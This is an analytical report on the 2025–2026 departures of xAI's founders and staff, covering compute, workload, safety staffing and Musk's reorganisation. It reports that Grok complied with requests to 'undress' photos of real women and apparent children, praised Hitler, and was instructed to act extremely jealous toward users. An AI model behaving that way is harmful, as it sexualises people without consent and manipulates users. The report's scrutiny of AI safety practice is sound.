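xAI had a great deal of computing power. In November 2025 it planned a solar farm beside Colossus with an output of 30 megawatts, about a tenth of the site's estimated power use, which implies that Colossus used around 300 megawatts. On 30 December it bought a third building in Memphis. It intended to raise its training capacity to nearly two gigawatts and to install at least a million graphics processing units, the chips that do the calculations in AI training. Much of this was still a plan in February, but few companies had anything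 comparable. Later in 2026 Anthropic became a paying customer of Colossus, so the company with the better models was short of chips that xAI could spare.

By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI gained little from its extra computing. Training took 5 × 10^26 calculations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. On these figures, xAI used more than seven times as much computing as OpenAI, yet GPT-5, released a month later, scored about three points higher. Epoch labels both estimates "Speculative". The comparison with the Chinese company DeepSeek is more robust because the difference is so large. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 in December 2025 with about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total.

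A larger cluster can greatly shorten a training run. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145 days with 100,000 chips and about two weeks with a million. But a leading model also depends on the following work.

Pretraining a model takes roughly six calculations per adjustable value for each token it learns from. A company with ten times the computing can enlarge the model, the text or both. Once it runs out of good text, it has to repeat text or use worse material, and both bring smaller gains. Useful data for coding agents is scarcer still, since it includes long attempts at real tasks and a record of whether they worked. OpenAI and Anthropic could learn from the failures of their popular products, while xAI had much less of this experience.

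A model's average prediction error falls more and more slowly as a pretraining run grows, so each further improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. Before the run starts, engineers also have to choose the model's structure, the mixture of text and how much each training step adjusts the model. If they choose badly, a bigger cluster produces an expensive, mediocre model. Chips also fail regularly in a cluster of this size, and engineers have to keep the run going when they do.

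**Post-training.** *tdko's Shortform* relayed xAI's statement that it had spent similar amounts of computing on pretraining and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, needs tasks of the right difficulty. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the variance in its results is *p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is one half and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, because then there is no better attempt to reinforce. More chips use up a set of tasks faster, and people then have to write harder ones, with automatic checks that the model can't cheat.

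Researchers find better methods by trying many ideas on small models and testing the best ones at larger sizes. This takes both chips and people who have good ideas and can tell a real improvement from luck. A method that halves the computing needed for a given result helps as much as doubling the number of chips. Epoch's estimates suggest that OpenAI and DeepSeek had found more of these savings than xAI, whose technical team was small and shrinking.

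### Training on OpenAI's outputs

xAI found part of its training material in its competitors' models. In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. He argued that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

In distillation, engineers give prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and train another model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write examples, and it gives the student good answers to learn from for almost any question its developers can think of.

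Distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead. A student model learns from its teacher model's answers, including the mistakes, and can't get better answers from it than the teacher can produce. OpenAI also hides most of its models' intermediate reasoning from outside users, and a developer who copies only the final answers misses much of what makes a model reliable over a long task. Heavy distillation could therefore produce a model that chats as well as its rivals but does worse as an agent, which is roughly what the tests found.

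Musk's testimony doesn't establish that this happened. "Partly" could mean a small set of examples or a large share of post-training, and he didn't show that any particular version of Grok depended on it. His admission does confirm that xAI thought OpenAI's models were worth learning from. If Musk was right that the practice is common, it gave xAI no special advantage.

### What "better performance" asked of each team

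A demand to match OpenAI and Anthropic meant different work for different people at xAI:

- The data staff had to find or commission material that Grok had not yet learned from, especially examples of long software tasks.
- The pretraining team had to design a new model and commit a large part of the cluster to it for weeks or months, with limited ways to correct a bad decision halfway.
- The reasoning team, which Wu led until 9 February, had to build harder tasks and reliable checks, then find out why the model failed at them. The pretrained model limited how far this could go.
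- The coding team, which Kroiss now oversaw, had to turn the model into a product that developers would choose over Codex or Claude Code. It also depended on the other teams for most improvements in the model.
- The infrastructure engineers had to keep the chips running and divide them between the next big run, everyone's experiments and the people using Grok that day.

These demands compete for chips and researchers. Chips that serve users or run experiments are unavailable for pretraining, and a researcher repairing a product isn't working on the next model. Since Grok was already level with its rivals in chat, the pressure in early 2026 probably fell hardest on the reasoning and coding teams. A manager who promised Musk a competitive Macrohard by a certain date was also committing the data, pretraining and infrastructure staff.

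## What did other departing staff say about workload, goals and "boring" work?

Several researchers who left xAI in early 2026 spoke publicly only about what they planned to build next. A few said more, and their complaints don't closely match the *Financial Times*'s account. The newspaper's sources thought that xAI's leaders had promised Musk too much. The former employees who spoke to The Verge, a technology news site, objected more to the goal itself, because they thought xAI was copying its rivals.

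### Two former employees

The fullest account is *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), which The Verge published on 13 February, three days after Ba announced his resignation. Most of the criticism in it comes from two men Field did not name. One had left earlier in the year and feared retaliation. The other had left before Musk reorganised xAI in February. Both had probably gone by the time Ba resigned, and Field quoted neither on why Ba or Wu left.

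The first man said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". It released new versions very quickly, but he thought none was a large jump beyond what OpenAI, Anthropic or other companies already had. The second man said xAI could not beat OpenAI by doing what OpenAI had done a year earlier, that it made almost no risky bets, and that it would not attempt anything nobody had done before.

The test results partly support them, since Grok kept improving without gaining ground on the best models. But Grok 4 was a leading model when it came out, so the first man's "never" is too strong if he meant model quality.

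The claim about risky bets is also hard to reconcile with Macrohard's ambition and xAI's enormous spending on data centres. The second man may have been thinking of research, where a risky bet would be an untested model design or training method. Musk's later admission that xAI had trained Grok partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models is consistent with this interpretation.

The first man also felt that xAI's leaders disagreed about which product features should come first, and that infighting sometimes stalled progress. He said staff settled many decisions about what to release in a group chat on X that included Musk and the whole company. That can be quick, but a team that has planned its month around one feature may lose the work when someone in the chat favours another.

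This part of Field's article comes closest to the "tensions" reported in the *Financial Times*, though those were over demands for better models. People at a company can disagree about features even if nobody is asking for too much.

The second man said that engineers sent their code straight to users, and that for a long time no person reviewed it first. He also said that people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If many of his colleagues felt the same way, few would have told Musk that a deadline was impossible.

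The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* called the catch-up problem a "common complaint", but Field's two interviews only show what two people saw, and can't establish how common their opinions were. The two men may also have spoken to the *Financial Times*, so their accounts aren't necessarily independent of the newspaper's. Both accused xAI of neglecting safety as well, so catching up was not their only complaint.

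### Too hard or too imitative?

Suppose Musk wants a coding agent as good as Claude Code by June. One engineer objects that June is too soon. Another thinks the team could meet the deadline, but that Anthropic will have made further progress by then, so xAI should build something Anthropic doesn't have. More time, more staff or a lower target would satisfy the first engineer but not the second.

Both complaints are about catching up, so they are easy to confuse. The *Financial Times* reported that staff complained about overpromising, which is the first complaint. Nolan also mentioned reported tensions over the pace of product development and over technical demands, either of which could make a goal too hard. Field's two sources made the second complaint, and neither said in the article that xAI's goals were out of reach.

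A fast company can still feel stuck if it only copies its rivals. If xAI starts copying each feature only when a rival releases it, and needs six months to do so, it will always be six months behind, or about seven points on Epoch AI's index. Working faster would narrow the gap, but to close it xAI would have to start on some things before its rivals have shown that they work.

Someone could hold both views. Matching a rival's work is in one way easier than doing something original, because the rival has already shown it can be done. But the rival's releases also set the schedule, and a team may find the schedule exhausting and the work dull.

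Which complaint was more common matters a good deal for the *Financial Times*'s explanation. If staff left because the goals were too hard, pressure drove them out in the ordinary sense. If they left because the goals were too imitative, xAI's decision to chase OpenAI and Anthropic still helped to cause the exits, but Musk could have lost the same people even if he had relaxed every deadline.

### Where "boring" came from

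The word "boring" came from one researcher, Vahid Kazemi. He wrote on X, in a post Field quoted, that "all AI labs are building the exact same thing, and it's boring". He thought there was room for more creativity and said he was starting something new.

Kazemi was complaining about the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic as well as xAI. Field's second source, by contrast, thought xAI was a year behind a company that was doing new things. A Grok that matched the best models might have satisfied that source, but Kazemi would presumably have been just as bored.

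The remark became broader as other outlets repeated it. The Hans India's *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Exits* ran under a headline in which "Researchers" call AI work boring, but it quoted only Kazemi saying so. Because the first half of the headline is about the founders, a hurried reader could easily conclude that Ba and Wu had found xAI boring, which neither of them wrote.

The Decoder combined the remark with Field's interviews. After quoting the phrase about the catch-up phase, it added that the labs were all trying to do the same thing anyway. Kazemi had made that point, but The Decoder presented it as part of a shared complaint about xAI.

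Kazemi gave NBC News a longer explanation, which Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026) summarised. He said he had quit just before SpaceX bought xAI, and mentioned 12-hour days and how similar the major laboratories' work was. He also suggested that the merger had made some employees reconsider staying, since a small AI company could grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company".

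So his reasons included at least workload and boredom, and he did not say in either case that xAI's goals were unrealistic. The merger cannot have prompted his exit if he left before it, although he may have known it was coming.

### How long were the hours?

Mike Liberatore was xAI's chief financial officer for about three months in 2025. *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025), the Irish Times' reprint of a *Financial Times* article, quoted his LinkedIn post, in which he counted 102 days, seven days a week in the office and more than 120 hours a week. That is over 17 hours every day. By comparison, twelve-hour days add up to 60 hours over a five-day week and 84 over seven days. Liberatore may have been describing his worst weeks, but even a much lower average would be extreme.

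In August, TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reported that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic also described long hours, saying that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. Kazemi's 12-hour days would not have stood out at either company. Liberatore went to OpenAI when he left xAI.

This makes workload a weak explanation for why xAI in particular lost so many people, especially those who went to rivals. It could still explain why a tired employee left at all. Employees may also tolerate a 90-hour week more readily when they think their company is winning. If so, the hours and the catch-up problem would have made each other worse, though none of the leavers quoted here said that.

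### What "burnout" meant

Reports on the exits often mention burnout, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

The Irish Times used "burnout" in its usual sense of exhaustion from work. Its reporters spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies, mostly about Tesla and xAI. These sources described an increase in people quitting because of burnout or disillusionment with Musk's changes of strategy, mass lay-offs and politics. Many others had left happily after long service. One of Musk's advisers said that he quickly "burns through deputies" and that the round-the-clock way of working did not suit everybody.

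The same article, published more than four months before Ba resigned, connects the workload with OpenAI. Senior colleagues said the launch of ChatGPT had made Musk more intense, and employees thought his rivalry with Altman was causing the pressure on them. A senior person who had recently left said Musk was "spending every waking moment trying to put Sam out of business". This is better evidence for the newspaper's February account than most of what other outlets published afterwards, because it was published before anyone had to explain Ba's exit. But it comes from the same newspaper, and some of the sources may have worked at Tesla.

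At about the time of Field's article, the news site Futurism used "burned out" in a quite different sense. Tangermann's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* (the full headline adds "and Lack of Innovation") took its testimony from Field's interviews with former staff. It describes people frustrated with xAI's ethics and slow technical progress and contains nothing about hours or exhaustion, so "fed up" would have been more accurate. The headline is not evidence of overwork, and counting the article alongside Field's would count the same two men twice.

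The Hans India claimed in the summary under its headline that senior researchers were leaving because of "burnout, unrealistic goals, and a lack of creativity in AI work". The article has no example of burnout. The unrealistic goals come from the *Financial Times*'s account of overpromising, and the lack of creativity comes from Kazemi. The summary therefore combines reasons from different sources, and no single researcher is known to have left for all three.

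In March, The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up* cited insiders who blamed the departures on burnout and Musk's management style, and several people familiar with xAI said morale was poor. Curry (2026), in *Elon Musk Rebuilding xAI Amid High Employee Turnover, Founder Departures*, also from March, attributed the past year's turnover to extremely heavy workloads, a requirement to work in the office and lucrative offers from rivals. Curry gave no source for these reasons, so they are not new testimony, but they are plausible and agree with what Kazemi and Liberatore said about their own jobs.

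### The executives who left in 2025

xAI had already lost much of its senior management before the founders left in numbers. The Irish Times listed many of the exits, including several at X, which xAI had bought that March.

| Name | Position | Left in 2025 | Reported reason or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Yaccarino | Chief executive of X | July | Frustration with Musk's unilateral decisions and his criticism over advertising revenue |
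| Mike Liberatore | Chief financial officer of xAI | July | Clashes over company structure and financial targets; joined OpenAI |
| Robert Keele | General counsel of xAI | August | Wanted more time with his two small children |
| Igor Babuschkin | Founder and chief engineer of xAI | August | Started his own venture |
| Haofei Wang | Head of product engineering at X | By September | None given |
| Patrick Traughber | Head of consumer product and payments at X | By September | None given |
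| Uday Ruddarraju | Head of infrastructure engineering at X and xAI | By September | Joined OpenAI |

Most of these people worked on finance, legal matters or X's products, so their exits are weak evidence of how hard it was to improve Grok. Babuschkin and Ruddarraju are the clearest exceptions.

*Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Saeedy and Jin (2025), reported that several executives had left after disputes with Jared Birchall and John Hering, two of Musk's closest advisers. The two men ran xAI day to day, while Musk made the final decisions. Some executives objected to the advisers' management and felt that xAI had no formal chain of command. Some also said they left because they thought certain financial projections were unrealistic. They had questioned internally the role of Excession, Musk's family office, in managing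 some of xAI's cash and accounts.

The complaint about the chain of command resembles what Field's first source said five months later about the company-wide chat. The people who made the complaint knew the business side, and Field's source knew how xAI chose its features, so their agreement makes both accounts somewhat more credible. They were probably describing the same habit Musk had of making decisions himself, wherever he happened to be talking to people.

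Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told the *Journal* that any suggestion of improper finances was "false and defamatory" and that PricewaterhouseCoopers audited them. This answers a charge of bad bookkeeping, but an auditor checks a company's past accounts and does not guarantee that it will meet its forecasts. A person close to xAI told Saeedy and Jin that the company had full confidence in its forecasts. Figures Bloomberg later obtained support the executives, since xAI was well short of its revenue target for the year by the end of September.

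The *Journal* did not identify the executives who had clashed with Birchall and Hering, as Gizmodo's *What's Driving the Turnover at Musk's AI Startup?* pointed out. Saeedy and Jin included Babuschkin in a list of recent departures, but that does not mean he took part in the dispute. The Irish Times did name Liberatore as one of the executives who had fallen out with Musk's inner circle over the company's structure and tough financial targets.

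De Laurentiis, in *Elon Musk increasingly alone. Two more co-founders leave xAI*, compared the *Journal*'s report with the *Financial Times*'s account of overpromising. In both, staff thought xAI had set itself numbers or dates it could not meet, but the executives in the *Journal*'s report objected to financial forecasts, not to promises about Grok.

### Leavers who praised the work

Some of those who left wrote that they liked the intensity. Liberatore gave a tally of his hours and added that he loved working hard. Wu and Ba also wrote warmly about the effort in their farewell posts.

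Keele's farewell is the most mixed. He posted an AI-generated video of a lawyer in a suit, screaming while shovelling molten coal, and wrote that he did not see his toddlers enough. Gizmodo also quoted him calling the job "a dream" and his time with Musk "the adventure of a lifetime", before he mentioned "daylight between our worldviews" without explaining what he meant.

Another former employee, who was starting a company called Nuraline with other former xAI staff, wrote that xAI had shown him a clear way to improve AI at any problem people can define and measure. In the same post, which Field quoted, he complained that human errors could ruin a capable model, but did not say whose errors he meant.

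Some of this praise may be cautious. According to The Irish Times, most people who leave Musk's companies don't criticise him, for fear of retribution. But that fear doesn't explain every enthusiastic post. In March 2026, after the first six founders had gone, xAI engineer Giri Kuncoro wrote on X that he had just closed his laptop at 5:30 in the morning after 19 hours of work and had "never felt more alive". Bhattacharya (2026), in *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post*, noted that Kuncoro had only recently joined. He had reason to please his employer and had not yet had to work that way for a year.

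## Was neglect of safety a reason to leave?

The two anonymous former employees who told The Verge that xAI was copying its rivals also accused it of neglecting safety. Both had apparently left before the February reorganisation. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," the first man said. He said the company had let its safety team go and that almost no safety review of the models remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse imagery. The second man said xAI did no safety work on either the image generator or the chatbot. He thought Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because Musk saw safety measures as censorship.

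The first man said many colleagues were disillusioned by the disregard for safety and by Grok's turn towards sexual content. That is a possible reason to leave, but Field's article doesn't name anyone who left because of it.

"Safety" covers two jobs here. One is to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping its developers' control. The other is to stop it from producing abusive or illegal content for ordinary users. A researcher can care a great deal about the first and very little about the second.

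### The safety staff

There is good evidence that xAI's safety team was tiny. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from early February 2026, drew on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

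Three of the few senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour at xAI announced their departures in early December. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, who all posted the news on X without giving a reason. Mu wrote that it had been a privilege to lead the safety team through xAI's first risk framework and its first model cards, the documents in which a developer publishes a model's safety results.

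These departures support the first man's claim that the safety team had collapsed. They don't show that xAI "let it go", because the three leaders may have resigned.

The organisation chart that Musk published in February is weaker evidence. Field noticed that it showed no safety team, but Musk had divided the company by product, and safety staff could have worked inside any of the four groups. By then, xAI had also advertised several safety jobs after the scandal over Grok's sexual images, including one for an engineer to build models that detect abuse, spam and risks to children.

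Musk answered the criticism on X. He argued that everyone at the company was responsible for safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's website that gets some other facts about xAI wrong. He wrote that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without a large separate safety department, and that such departments were often "fake", existing mainly to reassure outsiders.

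He has a point, because the engineers who build a product can often fix a hazard that a separate department can only report. But even if everyone is responsible for safety, someone has to receive warnings and be able to delay a release. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety staff at X struggled to find out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

### What xAI put in writing

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no system card, the safety report that leading laboratories usually issue with a new model. According to Fortune (2025), xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. xAI (2025) then produced a Risk Management Framework, dated 20 August, and updated its rules on 30 December in the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

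In the December document, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate must also be below one in two on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit is very loose, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

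xAI also wrote that it reviewed test results and safeguards before release, that staff could report breaches anonymously, and that "risk owners", whom it did not name, would carry out audits. It described watching the public use Grok on X as a way to find risks and respond to them quickly. In practice, this means discovering some failures only after release.

The framework and the former employees' accounts may both be accurate. If the review consisted mainly of automated tests, an engineer might never have met anyone whose job was to question a release.

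Neither numerical limit covers sexual images. The framework deals mainly with extreme harms, including those California law defines as catastrophic, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. xAI could have followed every rule in the framework and still had the scandal that was under way when it updated it.

### The deepfake affair

In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. Users asked Grok to "undress" photographs of real women, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

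Estimates of the number of images vary. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, gives a total of more than 1 million. Intelligibberish puts the peak at about 6,700 an hour, but the Center's total averages about 11,400 an hour over the whole period. The researchers probably used different definitions or samples.

Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. Someone who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress people since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

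California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. On 3 February, a week before Ba announced his resignation, French authorities searched X's offices in Paris (Branch, *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, 2026). By then xAI had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and added some guardrails, according to CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026). Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal.

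The affair was therefore still causing xAI serious trouble when Ba and Wu left. Nolan reported that Ba led the company's safety efforts as well as its research, so it happened in an area he was responsible for. He may have been tired of dealing with it, or Musk may have blamed him for it, but nobody has reported either.

Wu's job was further from the problem, since he led work on reasoning. The Decoder took his warm thanks to Musk as a sign that his exit probably had nothing to do with the controversies, but his job is better evidence of that.

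### Ba and the Kim lawsuit

A former subordinate has accused Ba of doing almost the opposite of fighting for stricter safety rules. If he had fought for them and lost, neglect of safety would be a convincing explanation for his resignation.

Devin Kim, an engineer who reported to Ba from December 2024, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026. *Complaint, Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and told Kim that AI would kill everyone anyway. It also alleges that Ba wanted xAI to build superintelligence first, whatever the consequences, and that he resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4 in July 2025.

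Another allegation concerns the release of a coding model in August 2025. Kim claims that Ba misrepresented the model to avoid tests required by European law, and that Ba indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Musk eventually had to intervene, according to the complaint.

Kim had moved to the safety team full-time in July, after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. He studied whether the model discriminated between racial groups and planned to present the work to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. Ba fired him on the 15th. Kim may have made up a third or more of the team, if the *Washington Post*'s count is right. His lawyers say most of the other members left after him.

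These are one side's allegations in a claim for damages. Kim also has a professional interest in AI safety. A week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced his new job at the non-profit. The complaint presents Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center and advised xAI on safety, as Kim's main ally. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) reported that TechCrunch had asked Ba for comment.

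TechCrunch also pointed out that the lawsuit does not blame Musk. Kim's lawyers say that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. But Field's second source held Musk responsible for the lack of safety. CNN's source similarly said that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok, KEYT reported in January.

Musk could have insisted on legally required tests while treating any further limit on Grok's content as censorship, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. His public position on the images was similar. X said it would block sexualised edits of real people where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make them in the Grok app.

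If Kim's description of Ba is roughly right, Ba did not resign in protest at weak safety rules. He might still have lost Musk's confidence over how he handled them. According to the complaint, Musk told Kim three days before the firing that Ba had been unable to name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models.

### What the founders said

Of the six founders who had left by 10 February, only Babuschkin clearly connected his next step with safety. When he left in August 2025, he wrote that he wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025). His new firm, Babuschkin Ventures, would support safety research and invest in start-ups. According to Storyboard18, he drew inspiration from a dinner where he discussed how to build AI safely with Max Tegmark of the Future of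 Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology.

Babuschkin's statement shows that he was drawn to safety research, but it is much weaker evidence that xAI's failings made him leave. Some reports mention his departure together with Grok's posts about Hitler, which came about five weeks before he announced it. But he wrote proudly about xAI, including his part in building its Memphis data centre, and the reports on his departure quote no criticism of its safety work.

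Neither Ba nor Wu gave safety as a reason for leaving. Ba predicted that AI might begin to improve itself within a year. That prospect would alarm many safety researchers, but Ba wrote about it with excitement and expressed no wish to slow it down.

### Haste and safety

Pressure to catch up can weaken safety because tests take time, and a team trying to match a rival's release has a reason to skip them. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) concluded that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in his eagerness to overtake OpenAI. If Kim's allegation about the coding model is true, Ba clearly made the same choice.

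The competition for users gave xAI another reason to relax its rules. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people talked to Grok, and that the company loosened its limits on sexual material as he pushed for popularity. They also reported that xAI's written instructions told Ani to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. From 1 to 19 January, while the undressing scandal was in the news, they found that Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Other publicity may explain some of the increase, but the scandal was hardly reducing demand for Grok.

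Haste doesn't fully explain xAI's neglect of safety, because OpenAI was racing too and still employed dozens of safety staff. xAI could also have afforded thirty safety specialists. At $1 million a year each, they would have cost about $30 million a year, roughly what the company was spending every day in 2025. Musk's dislike of restrictions was a separate cause, and he would probably have wanted a less guarded chatbot even if xAI had been in the lead. Ashley St. Clair, who was in a custody dispute with him, told the *Post* that he often showed her messages in which he asked engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for bold and unconcerned with what others think.

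The two kinds of pressure also fell on different people. The deepfake affair came from an image tool and a push for more users, whereas the *Financial Times* linked Ba's resignation to demands for better models. An engineer working on Grok's coding could have been worn out by those demands without dealing with the image generator. The safety staff and the people who trained Grok on explicit material had a much more direct reason to object to what xAI was doing. Some of those trainers were alarmed when the company asked them to sign a waiver accepting that the work could be traumatising.

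Ba was unusual in being responsible for both research and safety. He had to decide how much time to give to safety tests, and each week of testing could delay a model that Musk already thought was late.

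## Did the founders resign, or did Musk push them out?

Both are true, sometimes of the same founder. Guodong Zhang resigned in March 2026 after Musk had reportedly blamed him for xAI's weak coding product and taken away his main duties. Jimmy Ba and Tony Wu had also lost some of their responsibilities before they left in February, though no outlet has established whether their leaving was first their idea or Musk's.

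### Musk's account

Musk gave his account of the departures at the February all-staff meeting, which he later made public on X. He said xAI had grown to a size that required a different organisation. Newser quoted him as saying that some people were "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. He also called the work a grind and said xAI was recruiting aggressively. AIChief's *Musk Says xAI Exits Were 'Push,' Not Poaching* summarised his position as being about people's fit with the organisation rather than their performance.

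Musk also wrote on X that he had reorganised xAI to "improve speed of execution" and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus*).

The new xAI had four divisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026):

- Grok's chatbot and voice product
- Coding
- Imagine, which generates images and video
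- Macrohard

Musk put one of the remaining founders, Toby Pohlen, in charge of Macrohard. Zhang led both Imagine and the coding product, Grok Code, according to Business Insider's April article *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk*. Two more founders, Manuel Kroiss and Zihang Dai, worked on coding.

The new structure had four divisions, all built around products. Neither research, which Ba had led, nor reasoning, which Wu had led, had its own division, though every product needs both. Musk may have abolished Ba and Wu's jobs, or he may have left them out of the structure because he already knew they were leaving.

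The timing suggests that Musk knew. AIChief places the all-hands on the evening of Tuesday 10 February, while Bloomberg Law dates it to Wednesday, perhaps because the recording became public that day. The Information reported that Ba announced his exit late on Tuesday. If the meeting was also on Tuesday, Musk must have planned the four divisions before Ba posted anything, since reorganising a company of that size takes more than an hour or two. In that case, the meeting was probably also the staff call that the *Financial Times* had reported from a single anonymous source. That claim would then be one of the few in its February article that the public can check.

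Musk told staff that "velocity and acceleration" were what mattered, and that whoever moved faster would lead. So he didn't deny that xAI was trying to catch up. He presented the exits as a downside of speeding up, whereas the *Financial Times* linked Ba's exit to tensions over the same push.

His explanation has weaknesses. "Parting ways" leaves open who decided to part, and in the remarks these outlets quoted he did not name Ba or Wu. The explanation also can't account for everyone who left. Vahid Kazemi, the researcher who called the industry's work boring, said he had quit before the merger. At least three of the others leaving were starting something together, which usually takes some planning.

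Musk also had a reason to prefer this version. With the SpaceX share sale approaching, investors would rather hear that he removed people who were wrong for the company than that good people left him. TechCrunch, as quoted by Newser, wrote that his comments seemed "designed to control the narrative". The same suspicion applies to the founders, since someone who has lost a job would usually rather say they chose to leave.

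### What happened to Ba's and Wu's jobs

Business Insider reported that xAI had narrowed Ba's and Wu's roles before they left in February. This is the best evidence that their exits were not simply their own idea. The article doesn't give a date or reason for the change.

Wu's role probably shrank not long before he left. In *xAI*, an organisation chart last updated on 23 November 2025, Wayt (2025) described Wu and Zhang as two of the most important figures at the company and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. Wu announced his exit 78 days later, so unless the chart was already out of date, his role was reduced during that period.

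But Wayt also wrote that Musk's list of direct reports often changed. Losing part of a senior job is therefore a weaker sign of disgrace at xAI than it would be at a bank or a university. Wu could have expected to get some of his work back the next time Musk rearranged senior jobs.

Less is known about where Ba's duties went. Kroiss may have gained some of Ba's authority over the technical teams when promoted in February to steady the coding work, but none of the reports makes that connection.

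### How a demotion turns into a resignation

A head of research has influence because people report to him, he decides whose experiments get chips, and he helps choose which model the company trains next. The owner can give these powers to others without dismissing him. He keeps his title and salary, but has to ask a colleague for chips he used to hand out himself. If he cares about the work, he will probably start thinking about leaving.

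The owner then gets the vacancy he wanted without firing anyone, and the researcher can write a friendly farewell post. Both can truthfully say that the researcher resigned. In extreme cases, courts can treat such a resignation as a dismissal, called constructive dismissal, but an executive whose job was somewhat reduced would usually struggle to prove it.

The same sequence can also begin with an employee's decision to leave. Suppose Ba told Musk in January that he planned to leave in a few weeks. Musk would have been sensible to start handing Ba's duties to other people. Colleagues who didn't know about the conversation would have seen Ba lose his duties and then resign, and might well have told a reporter that Musk had forced him out.

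To tell these cases apart, one would need to know whether Ba gave notice before or after his duties moved. Other evidence would help:

- An offer of more money or a bigger team would suggest that Musk wanted him to stay.
- A severance payment, or permission to keep shares he had not yet earned, would suggest a negotiated exit. People who simply quit usually get neither.
- A company registered in his name, or talks with investors, from before his role shrank would suggest that he had already decided to go.

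The reports on Ba and Wu contain none of this. Neither man named a new employer, so a rival probably hadn't hired them away. Musk may have pushed them out, or they may have been tired and wanted a rest.

Still, the evidence leans towards Musk having pushed them out. He was unhappy with Grok before either man left, he was reportedly reviewing his leaders, and both men had lost some of their responsibilities. Musk may never have asked them to go, but it seems unlikely that he tried very hard to keep them.

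### The last five founders

The other five founders all left within 45 days of Ba's announcement.

| Founder | Work at xAI | Left | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Pohlen | Computer-use team, then Macrohard | Late February | Sixteen days after taking over Macrohard |
| Zihang Dai | Grok Code | Week of 9 March | During Musk's review of the coding work |
| Guodong Zhang | Grok Code and Imagine | Announced 12 March | Musk blamed him for the coding product and removed his main duties |
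| Manuel Kroiss | Pretraining and coding | Reported 25 March | Told people he was leaving |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's chief of staff in practice | 27 March | Lost access to company systems |

The date of Pohlen's exit is an estimate. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions his exit alongside Macrohard's pause "in the past days", which could suggest mid-March. But if he took over Macrohard at the all-hands, his sixteen days would have ended on 26 or 27 February. Business Insider also lists him ahead of Dai and Zhang.

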